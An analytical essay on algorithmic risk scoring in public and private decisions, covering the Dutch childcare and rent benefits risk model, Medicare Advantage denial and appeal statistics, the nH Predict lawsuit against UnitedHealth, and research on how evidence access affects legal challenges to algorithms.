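Investigators know almost exactly whom the Dutch benefits risk model selected. Between 2014 and 2019, it selected applications from about 80,000 people, and officials then checked them by hand. The government has case files and the results of the checks, but it still cannot say which of these people the model should not have selected.

The model belonged to Toeslagen, the part of the Dutch tax authority that paid rent and childcare benefits. Toeslagen was at the centre of a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of childcare benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. People still disagree about the model's role in the scandal, but the model was certainly a self-learning system, because Toeslagen kept refitting it on applications that the model itself had selected.

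### The monthly run

Toeslagen pays Dutch benefits as monthly advances based on applicants' expected income and expenses, sets the final amount after the year ends, and reclaims any excess. *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), an investigation Toeslagen commissioned from the consulting firm PwC, explains that the model was supposed to catch errors before the money was paid. Toeslagen built it quickly because parliament wanted action against fraud.

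The Dutch finance ministry described the procedure in a letter to parliament in November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, before payment, Toeslagen's main computer system prepared draft awards. The model gave each draft a score from 0 to 1, with separate scores for rent and childcare benefit. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Toeslagen sent the highest-scoring drafts to its staff, and the number depended on how many files they could handle that month.

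New applicants whom the model selected got no money until an official had dealt with their file, which took a month and sometimes several. People already receiving a benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. The ministry acknowledged that the wait could cause new applicants financial trouble.

According to the ministry, the officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. PwC interviewed 56 employees and heard a slightly different account. The officials did not see the scores but knew that the files they received had high ones, and some may have searched especially hard for a problem that would confirm the score. Hiding the score does little against automation bias if officials know that it is high. Officials who did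 not know why an application had been selected also could not explain the selection to the parent.

### What the model learned from

Toeslagen's staff built the model in 2013 from a list of indicators and from examples of correct and incorrect applications. One indicator was the distance between a child's home and the childcare centre. Another was whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably because staff assumed that applicants who entered a round number had not copied it from the contract. According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), an official analysis of the model, 42% of the selected rent applications had a rent divisible by ten, compared with 6% of all rent applications.

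Analysts then regularly added new examples, and the model recalculated which indicators and cut-off points best separated correct applications from incorrect ones. Many of the new examples were applications that the model had selected and officials had checked. This arrangement can produce selective labels and feedback loops, although the Ministerie van Financiën reported that officials also checked some applications chosen at random. A few dozen random checks among thousands of other examples would have changed little.

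In 2015 Toeslagen started a project called Green Lane to use random checks more systematically. It planned to sample low-scoring applications to find out whether staff could safely approve them without reviewing them. PwC reports that the sampling was too much work, and Toeslagen ended the project in 2016.

The verdicts in the training data were also unreliable. The ministry admitted that Toeslagen wrongly cut benefits when applicants did not send in documents or when its own staff failed to record them properly. According to Toeslagen's January 2024 data analysis, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, staff asked for evidence by letter in about 66,000 of the selected cases and received no documents in about 28,000 of them. If these cases went into the training data as incorrect applications, the model was partly learning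 to find people who don't answer official letters.

The model's training data also included verdicts on applications from people on a watch list. Toeslagen kept a register of fraud signals, known as FSV, and staff put about half of the people in it on this list, which sent all their applications to manual checks for a long time. In a second letter, from December 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) wrote that it was unclear why some people in the register were on the list and others were not. An official's unexplained suspicion about one person could therefore affect the scores of other people with similar characteristics.

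### The results of the checks

The data analysis covers 92,882 selections. Some people appear more than once, and the year 2013 is missing because its records are incomplete.

| Result of the check | Rent benefit | Childcare benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 26,069 | 10,181 | 36,250 |
| Reduced | 19,186 | 6,155 | 25,341 |
| Unchanged | 17,380 | 7,866 | 25,246 |
| Raised | 4,115 | 1,813 | 5,928 |

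Toeslagen stopped or reduced the benefit in 66% of cases. In the other third, people waited for an amount that was already correct or too low. Applicants filed about 3,700 objections, roughly one for every 16 benefits that Toeslagen stopped or reduced, and 334 cases went to court. An objection took about four months on average, and a court appeal took another nine or ten months.

PwC interpreted the 66% favourably. It reasoned that Toeslagen had spared more than 60,000 people a later demand for repayment by reducing provisional payments that were too high. This is true only if the reductions were right. In childcare cases, the checks lowered the yearly award by €4,488 on average. Toeslagen usually set the final award more than a year later, and it was on average €1,021 higher than the reduced one. For rent benefit, the average cut was €896 and the average later rise was €207. If each pair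 of averages covers the same cases, the final awards restored almost a quarter of the money. Some families' circumstances will have changed in the meantime, but it is unlikely that every cut prevented a repayment.

Toeslagen also often failed to send reminders that the law requires. When an applicant does not answer a request for evidence, or answers incompletely, Toeslagen must send a reminder and wait before stopping the benefit. According to the data analysis, staff had asked for evidence and sent no reminder in 24,828 cases, more than two thirds of all stopped benefits. Some of these applicants may have answered in full and so needed no reminder. In certain procedures, Toeslagen sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time, so the reminder came too late to help.

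### What the objections show

For a later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), Toeslagen employees who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 from other kinds of checks. Two professors supervised the work.

In the sample of 600 childcare files from the model, applicants had filed 67 objections or requests for revision, and 46 of these succeeded. For rent benefit, 19 of 35 succeeded. These figures may not be representative because the sample was stratified by outcome. The researchers took 100 childcare files from each of six groups: cases in which Toeslagen had stopped the benefit, made a large reduction, made a smaller reduction, made no change or increased the benefit, and cases of people whom the government had already recognised as victims of the scandal. Increases, for instance,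 made up a sixth of the sample but only 7% of real childcare cases.

One can correct for this by leaving out the group of recognised victims and weighting the other five groups by their real shares. The success rate for childcare is then between 67% and 70%, depending on how many reductions were large, almost the same as the raw 69%. The correction changes little because most of the challenges came from people whose benefit Toeslagen had stopped, and they won 21 out of 30. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

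Nobody challenged the decision in the other 70 files with a stopped childcare benefit. Had those people objected, fewer than 70% might have won, since people with good evidence are probably more likely to object. Some objections may also have succeeded only because a missing document arrived. But even if a much smaller share of the unchallenged decisions were wrong, there would be thousands of wrong decisions among the 36,250 stopped benefits.

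### A flag that outlasted the check

After a check, an official could mark an applicant for "deviating treatment". Every later application or change by that person went straight to manual handling, whatever its score. According to the 2024 study, one purpose was to stop people from undoing the result of the check. This is understandable when someone keeps entering a false income, but a parent whose benefit stopped because of a missing contract is also trying to undo the result by reapplying with the contract.

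Officials used the flag more often in files the model had selected than in files from other checks. For childcare benefit, they used it in 233 of 600 files selected by the model and in 186 of 600 files in a comparison group of people with very high awards. The difference was larger among people whose childcare benefit had been stopped, at 91 out of 100 compared with 51. For rent benefit, the figures were 214 and 90 out of 600, but the researchers later concluded that the comparison group for this benefit was unsuitable.

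The instructions did not make clear when an official should apply the flag. In the next round of manual handling, officials asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 childcare cases, so the flag may have caused less trouble than its name suggests. It still meant that one check led to another without any new sign of an error. Toeslagen has since deleted all flags more than a year old and tightened the rules.

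### Two indicators of nationality

One of the model's original indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". People with Dutch and another nationality counted as "yes", and a "no" raised the score. Toeslagen included the indicator partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because its staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality.

The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After Toeslagen explained it, the deputy ombudsman replied that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Finding out required checking whom the model actually selected. Toeslagen evaluated the model's technical performance and yield over the years, but the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that it had not thought enough about the output as a whole. It took a first step towards examining the output in 2018, and a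 proper review followed only in late 2019, when an advisory committee asked for one.

By then Toeslagen had stopped running the model because it needed the staff to handle a growing backlog of objections and complaints, not because of discrimination. Management shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. That same month, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

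The ministry argues that the model corrected itself, giving the nationality indicator less and less weight as it received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The ministry took the indicator's low predictive value as proof that nationality no longer helped distinguish correct applications from incorrect ones.

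The 2022 analysis gives reasons to doubt this. It compared the people whom the model selected with everyone who received the benefit.

| | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all | Rent: selected | Rent: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |
| Average income | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |

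The incomes are the applicant's for childcare benefit and the household's for rent benefit. The first row implies that, for both benefits, people without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely to be selected as Dutch nationals.

The second row concerns another indicator the model used, the time since a resident's Dutch citizen service number was activated. According to Toeslagen's data protection assessment, its purpose was to determine how long someone had been in the country. The ministry sent this assessment to parliament in November 2021 along with more than 70 other documents, but drew no attention to the indicator. Five months later the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) reported that this indicator, too, was linked to nationality. The information was already public, but only someone with a reason to look for a second indicator saw what it meant.

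When two indicators in a model are related, one can lose weight because the other captures much of the same information. The ministry itself had explained in December 2021 that a new indicator could make an older one irrelevant. The declining weight of "Dutch citizenship" is therefore weak evidence that the model had stopped treating foreigners differently. For the advisory committee, Toeslagen examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month in 2019, after it had removed the indicator. Of these applicants, 21% did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Removing the indicator did not eliminate the gap, which was about as large as the average over 2015 to 2019. Low incomes and single parenthood probably explain part of it, and the test is rough because the highest scores are not quite the same as the applications that officials checked.

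### Why nobody could reconstruct the selections

Parliament asked which indicators the model had used, when, and how heavily each had counted. In December 2021 the Ministry of Finance answered that it could list the indicators but could not state how any one indicator had affected the score over time. The weights and cut-off points changed whenever the model received new examples. The effect of an indicator also depended on the others. For example, two people registered at an address may be a single parent and a child or two adults without children, which would be unusual for a childcare benefit claim. The model therefore used the number of residents together with the number of children. If analysts had removed one of these indicators, the weights of the others would have shifted.

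The ministry is right that no single number can sum up an indicator's effect over six years, but an analyst with the model and data from one month could test its effect on a particular applicant. The analyst could change the applicant's answer on Dutch citizenship from "no" to "yes", leave everything else as it was, and see whether the applicant still ranked high enough for a check. Repeating this for every applicant without Dutch nationality would show how many were checked that month because of the indicator. The model already calculates the interactions between indicators, so they would not prevent this test.

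The test requires records, but the 2022 analysis could use no data from 2013. For 2014, Toeslagen found the list of cases but could not retrieve their indicator values from its archive. For each of the next five years, the analysts examined one monthly run to represent all recipients. Most of the surviving documents about the model were working papers that had never been in a central archive, and the ministry could not promise that the collection was complete. It also told parliament that it could not hand over the model itself because software cannot readily be turned into readable documents. The 2024 study did not try to judge whether the model had selected anyone rightly, and referred to the 2022 analysis for why a reconstruction was impossible.

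The ministry relied on averages instead of rerunning cases. The selected group differed from other recipients on many indicators, so the ministry concluded that a selected person would probably still have been in the highest risk group if one characteristic had been different. The averages cannot support this conclusion for everyone, because some people must have been just above the cut-off. The ministry also said that nobody was selected because of nationality alone. This is true, but nationality, like the second employer in the invented benefits formula, could still have been decisive for many people in combination with other facts.

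### Scores in other hands

In its December 2021 letter, the Ministerie van Financiën also told parliament that Toeslagen had not used the model in its CAF investigations. These targeted suspected organised fraud, often at a childcare agency, and could lead to checks on all the parents who used that agency. After questions from journalists, the ministry looked again and corrected its statement in April 2022. It said that a team that screened fraud signals had been adding the model's scores to its assessments and could pass them on to CAF investigators. Toeslagen had also used scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and in its own inquiry related to terrorist financing.

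PwC then tried to trace how officials had used the scores. It found them in 41 of the 79 preliminary assessments that the screening team had written between 2016 and 2019. In three of these, the scores were a factor in deciding whether to open a CAF investigation. Toeslagen also chose 107 addresses for the joint inspections at least partly because of a score, including 56 for which the score was the only reason. Officials later changed a benefit at 11 of the 107.

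These numbers are small compared with 92,882 selections, but they are incomplete. Colleagues within Toeslagen could usually get scores by asking for them, and nobody kept a record of these requests. PwC did not search individual employees' mailboxes. In the three CAF cases, PwC could not establish how many people had lost a benefit, because the final reports did not record this and another investigation had counted the people involved differently. If a score was wrong, it was no longer possible to find everyone who had relied on it.

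### The model, the law and the fraud teams

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box that amounted to racial profiling. In Amnesty's account, the model gave higher scores to applications that resembled earlier incorrect ones, learned from experience without anyone programming the changes, and reinforced existing inequalities. This account describes a discriminatory loop in which extra checks on foreigners produce the examples that justify more such checks.

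The evidence for the loop is mixed. The model did learn from its own selections, and the verdicts came from officials who knew they were looking at high-risk files. But it also learned from the many checks that found nothing wrong, and the ministry credits this for the indicator's falling weight. The gap between foreigners and Dutch nationals among the highest childcare scores in 2019 was about the same as the average gap among selected applicants over the preceding years. This suggests that the loop was not running out of control, but also that the model had not corrected itself. Only a large set of random checks could have settled the matter, by showing how often applications from each group really contained errors.

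Amnesty's charge of discrimination does not depend on the feedback loop. If a government may not use nationality to decide whom to investigate, using it was wrong from the first month, whether or not the model kept learning. The data protection authority's ruling also concerned the use of nationality, not the effects of retraining.

The 2024 study found no sign that officials treated people selected by the model more harshly than people in other checks. Officials telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as a landlord, somewhat more often in the model's cases, in 140 of 1,200 against 83. Recognised victims of the scandal were about equally common in both childcare samples, with 146 of 500 in the model's sample and 145 of 500 in the comparison group. These figures exclude files that the researchers had chosen because the person was a victim. The comparison group was selected by a simple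 fixed rule that picked awards above a certain amount, so people could become victims without a self-learning model.

The study did not examine whether the selections or the officials' decisions were correct. It also could not show whether the model's selections led to stopped or reduced benefits more often, because the researchers had given both samples the same mix of outcomes. The two supervising professors warned that officials might have been needlessly harsh in all the groups, which a finding of equal treatment would not rule out.

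Much of the harshness came from the way Toeslagen applied the law. Until October 2019, it treated entitlement to childcare benefit as all or nothing. If a parent received €10,000 a year but had failed to pay €200 of their own share of the childcare costs, Toeslagen could reclaim all €10,000. The model did not affect that amount. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, concludes that badly designed laws laid the basis for much of the suffering and that the distinction between fraud and mistakes had disappeared. It also blames the courts for failing to protect people.

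The debts then led to further penalties. Toeslagen could label someone as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and that person could then be refused a personal repayment plan. Among the cases the model selected, 12% of childcare cases received this label, but only 1% of rent cases did. The model scored both kinds of application, so the scores are unlikely to explain the difference. The 2024 study suggests that the cause may have been a rule that, in some periods, automatically applied the label to debts above a certain amount, since childcare debts were usually much larger.

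Other investigations did not need the model. CAF teams started with suspicions about an agency and then investigated the parents. Amnesty describes a case in which an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, using an ordinary database search. Of the roughly 80,000 people whom the model selected, about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal. That figure understates the harm to people who received only rent benefit, because the recovery scheme was set up for parents. It may also overstate the model's part in the harm to parents, since some of them will have been harmed by a different check.

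The model mainly influenced who was checked, while the strict application of the law largely determined how much a check could cost them. But the two causes cannot be separated completely, because the officials who applied the strict rules also supplied the verdicts from which the model learned. For example, according to the Ministerie van Financiën, officials found more errors in applications from parents who paid only a small share of their childcare costs, so a small share raised the score. The state covers up to 96% of the costs of parents with low incomes, so these parents pay the smallest shares and had the most to lose under the all-or-nothing rule. The model thus directed checks towards them.

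When Toeslagen began developing a replacement in 2020, it decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. The new system used fixed indicators without variable weights, and officials were to know why an application had been selected and tell the applicant. In December 2024, it was still undecided whether people should receive compensation simply because the old model had selected them.

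## How often people appeal and how often they win

People objected to about one in 16 of the Dutch benefit cuts, and most of the objections in a later sample succeeded. Other systems also have few appeals and many wins, and in those systems appeals correct only a small share of the errors. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal, and 80% of those win. The agency corrects 80 decisions and the other 920 stand. It would correct 100 if every appeal succeeded, and 160 if twice as many people appealed and 80% still won.

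A real agency knows how many people it refused, how many appealed and how many won, but not how many it wrongly refused. The overturn rate can't simply be applied to people who didn't appeal, because people decide for themselves whether to appeal, and someone with a payslip that proves their case is more likely to do so than someone who suspects the agency is right. If 80% of appeals succeed, the share of all refusals that were wrong may therefore be lower than 80%.

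Say the agency refuses 5,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly refused, 100 appeal and 80 win. Of the 4,000 rightly refused, 20 appeal and all lose. The overturn rate is then 80 out of 120, or 67%, although only 20% of the refusals were wrong. The overturn rate can also be lower than the share of refusals that were wrong, because some of the people with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

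### Denials in Medicare Advantage

The largest set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the data that insurers must submit to the government.

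Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed roughly 470,000 of the denials (11.5%) and did not challenge the other 3.6 million. Of the appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least partly, changing roughly 380,000 decisions.

If every denial changed on appeal was wrong and every one upheld was right, the share of wrong denials could range from 9%, if all the unchallenged denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. The appeal statistics alone are not enough to narrow this range. The assumption that every changed denial was wrong is also doubtful, since KFF points out that some appeals may succeed only because the original request lacked a document.

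The appeal rate is a poor guide to the strength of the cases, as comparing groups of denials shows. The table includes traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and requires prior authorisation for only a few services. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
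| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Kaiser only, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, all services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

If only people with strong cases appealed, groups with few appeals should have high success rates. Medical equipment has a low appeal rate and a high success rate. Kaiser's appeal rate is almost as low, but its success rate is the lowest of the Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF compared. The groups differ in too many other ways for these rates to show how the unchallenged cases would have ended.

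Out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, people appealed 75 in 2019 and 115 in 2024, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded each year. In 2024, about 93 of the 115 succeeded. Even if 75 of those appeals were certain to succeed, at least 18 of the other 40 did too. So the additional appeals people make as appealing becomes more common probably aren't hopeless, although the mix of treatments may have changed since 2019. This is still only weak evidence about the 885 denials that nobody appealed.

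Newer figures are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests in 2025, and that 67% of the appeals against those denials succeeded. The 12% cannot be compared directly with the previous year's 7.7%, because KFF weighted the 2025 percentages by enrolment. This gives more influence to UnitedHealth, which has many members, few requests per member and a high denial rate. The insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the share of denials that people appealed in 2025 is unknown, and an insurer that reports a 0% success rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

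### Which denials involve an algorithm

None of these figures shows whether an algorithm recommended a denial, sorted the files beforehand or had no part in the case, so nobody can yet calculate an overturn rate for algorithmic denials from the national data. Insurers do use artificial intelligence to review requests, and KFF thinks it partly explains why the median standard request gets an answer in about a day. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied with such technology.

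A pilot in traditional Medicare might eventually provide one. On 1 January 2026 the government launched WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. It tests artificial intelligence and other technology for prior authorisation of selected services, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. KFF described the pilot that month, before it had any results.

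Appeal results from WISeR will be hard to interpret. The last comparable figures for traditional Medicare are from 2022, because the reports for the next two years appear to include disputes about payment for services patients had already received. Success rates in 2022 also ranged from 22% to 64% depending on the service, so a 40% success rate for WISeR appeals could be high for one service and low for another.

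### The dispute over nH Predict

A lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital, has produced a more detailed account of how predictions and denials may be connected. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and which also serves other insurers. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that nH Predict estimates the length of stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much the patient's functioning will improve, what help they will need afterwards and how likely they are to return to hospital.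 Neither account makes clear whether naviHealth refits the tool on new patients, so it could be trained once or self-learning.

UnitedHealth says that the tool does not deny care. About 1,500 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) follow patients' stays and can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If a coordinator is unsure whether a stay still meets Medicare's criteria, one of about 122 physician medical directors reviews the case and decides without relying on nH Predict.

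But UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a stay. The prediction could therefore affect denials even if the company's account is accurate. If the tool predicts 17 days instead of 30, the coordinator may review the stay earlier, and a medical director may be able to end coverage sooner. The medical director could apply Medicare's criteria correctly on the day of the review and never see the prediction that influenced its timing.

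*Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to override patients' doctors, knowing that it had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. Potter explains that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. Because it covers only those denials, it has the same weakness as the national figures, in a more extreme form. If people appealed 0.2% of 100,000 denials and won 90% of the time, they would win 180 of 200 appeals, which would not show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The 0.2% is also more than fifty times lower than the appeal rate in KFF's data, perhaps because the plaintiffs counted policyholders while KFF counted denied requests.

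Other evidence suggests that the predictions mattered. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and reports that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages. A coordinator under such a target has a reason to follow the prediction even without authority to deny care.

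A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). This finding does not separate the tool's effect from that of naviHealth's staff and review procedures, which were introduced at the same time.

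The best-known case is that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and whose estate is the lead plaintiff. Potter writes that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group confirms that it received appeals on his behalf and did not cover the later care, but denies wrongdoing. The appeals therefore appear to have failed.

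By late September 2026 the court had not decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The rest of the case is a contract dispute about whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say one measure of their losses is how much policyholders overpaid for their insurance. If they win on that basis, policyholders could receive money without the court deciding which patients needed more days of care.

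On 1 September 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court has not yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action on behalf of all affected policyholders. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request this and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may slip because she has since asked both sides to propose new deadlines. In a similar case against Humana, another naviHealth customer, *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until April 2027 to file their last brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

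### Why most people do not appeal

Confusion is one likely reason so few people appeal. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a company's summary of earlier KFF work, suggests that people may not know they can appeal or may find the process intimidating. It mentions a survey in which many people did not know how to appeal. KFF adds that appeals can be complicated and time-consuming for patients and doctors, and that a quarter of insured adults have trouble understanding terms their insurer uses. These obstacles could explain the low appeal rate, but the findings don't measure how many appeals each one prevents.

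Illness and money probably make appealing even harder for patients in nursing facilities. If another day of care costs $400 and an appeal takes ten days, a family that keeps the patient in the facility risks $4,000. Even with an 80% chance of winning, that is a serious risk, and a family without $4,000 cannot take it. If they bring the patient home, a successful appeal may come too late to make up for the missed rehabilitation. A short deadline is another obstacle, because relatives have to find the medical records while arranging care. The people who appeal may therefore be the healthier and richer patients, or those whose relatives have time to help.

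Other systems add other obstacles. In Rotterdam, for example, secrecy and dependence on the benefit may have kept people from complaining. People who do not know about a model can still appeal by arguing that they qualify, but they are unlikely to ask for the data it used or to suspect that a prediction determined when the organisation reviewed their case.

It is less clear what makes people appeal more often. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, so low rates are not inevitable. However, Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so it may settle some disagreements before they become appeals. Doctors can also appeal on a patient's behalf, and this help seems likely to matter, particularly for patients too ill to appeal themselves. An insurer could test this by randomly selecting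 some denial letters to name the missing document and include a form for the doctor. It could then compare the number of appeals and the share that succeed between the two groups.

### Automatic review and payment during an appeal

Medicare Advantage already sends a case to an independent reviewer automatically if the insurer upholds its denial on appeal. Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act have no automatic medical review. Their overturn rates in 2025 were 47% and 43%, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may examine their own denials more carefully if they know an outsider will see the ones they uphold. That could explain some of the gap, although the three programmes also cover different patients and treatments.

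The automatic step helps only people who have already appealed once. In 2024, extending it to every denial would have added about 3.6 million reviews to the existing 470,000. If reviewers had overturned 20% of the additional denials, they would have changed about 730,000 decisions, nearly twice as many as appeals did.

An automatic review may overturn fewer denials than these figures suggest, because it relies on the same file. People often submit new evidence when they appeal, such as a doctor's letter, and some appeals succeed only because of it. A second reviewer who sees the same incomplete request may well deny it again. The reviewer would first need to ask the doctor for any missing documents, and would need to work independently of the person who made the original decision.

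If reviewing every unappealed denial is too expensive, an insurer or regulator can review a random sample. With a sample of 1,000, reviewers could estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about three percentage points. This would narrow the range of 9% to 98% enough to be useful, but it would not correct wrong denials outside the sample.

If the insurer kept paying during an appeal, the family would not have to risk $4,000. If 100 people appeal and 80 win, the insurer owes the money for those 80 anyway, so the extra cost is $4,000 for each of the 20 who lose, or $80,000. The cost would rise if free care encouraged people with weak cases to appeal. The insurer could reclaim the money from those who lose, but then poorer families would face the same risk, with the bill arriving later. The Dutch benefits system shows how much harm such repayment demands can do. For a short stay in a nursing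 facility, it seems better for the insurer to bear the loss, because it can spread the cost over all its members.

### Whether a won appeal changes the model

An appeal that gives one patient more days of care changes later predictions only if someone corrects the training data and refits the model. Even then, appeals help only slowly when few people make them. Suppose an insurer's model predicts 20 days of care for a type of patient who needs 30, and the insurer stops paying on the predicted day. Out of 100 patients, 10 appeal, and the 8 who win stay for 30 days. The other 92 go home on day 20. The average recorded stay is 20.8 days, so a model refitted on these stays predicts 20.8 days. The original prediction looks exactly right for 92 of the patients, because they left when the insurer stopped paying.

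If a share $a$ of patients appeal and a share $w$ of the appeals succeed, the gap $g$ between the predicted and the needed stay shrinks with each refit according to

$$g_{n+1} = (1 - aw)\,g_n.$$

If 10% of people appeal and 80% of them win, the gap shrinks by 8% with each refit, and after eight refits the prediction is still about five days too short. At the rates in the complaint against UnitedHealth, where 0.2% appeal and 90% of them win, it would take about 385 refits to halve the gap. If the insurer recorded the winners' stays as 20 days, the gap would never shrink.

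Corrections from appeals can also introduce a new bias. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two districts, North and South, and records each claim as an error. In North, 20% appeal, compared with 5% in South, perhaps because North has an advice centre. If 80% of appeals succeed in both districts, the agency corrects 160 records in North and 40 in South. A model refitted on these data will tend to treat applications from South as riskier, although claims there were valid just as often. The agency could count each corrected case several times to represent similar people who did not appeal, but that again assumes appellants are like everyone else. Reviewing a random sample of unchallenged refusals would be a safer way to get corrected records.

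Outsiders usually cannot tell whether any of this happens. In the nH Predict case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and what its developers wanted it to achieve, but the company does not have to produce the data, rules or source code. The plaintiffs may not learn whether one patient's success in winning extra days affects the prediction for the next patient unless one of the documents describes how naviHealth handles successful appeals.

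## What courts and legal rights to an explanation have achieved

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit needed a court order to see documents about how the tool works. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that access to such evidence matters more in a dispute than a good explanation. Stewart draws on 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm contributed to a decision against someone. The cases concern jobs, housing, health care, policing, benefits, credit and online platforms.

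Stewart distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail, and all five could happen at the benefits agency. An applicant may never learn why the agency withheld a payment (opacity). The agency may cite a second employer as the reason but refuse to show the payroll record (explanation without evidence). An applicant who gets the record may have nowhere to send it (no forum), or may meet an appeals officer who can decide on any grounds (no standards). Or the applicant may win the appeal while the error stays on file (no remedy). In Stewart's view, researchers and lawmakers have worked mostly on opacity.

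### Cases with and without evidence

Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Challengers had full access if they obtained the input data, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
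| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, challengers with some access succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. The one success without access was in California, which reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in 2021 after a public outcry. All six failures with full access involved online platforms, which US law largely shields from liability for what their users post.

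The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Challengers with access to the evidence succeeded in 94% of cases both when the organisation had given a detailed explanation and when it had given none. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to the evidence all lost.

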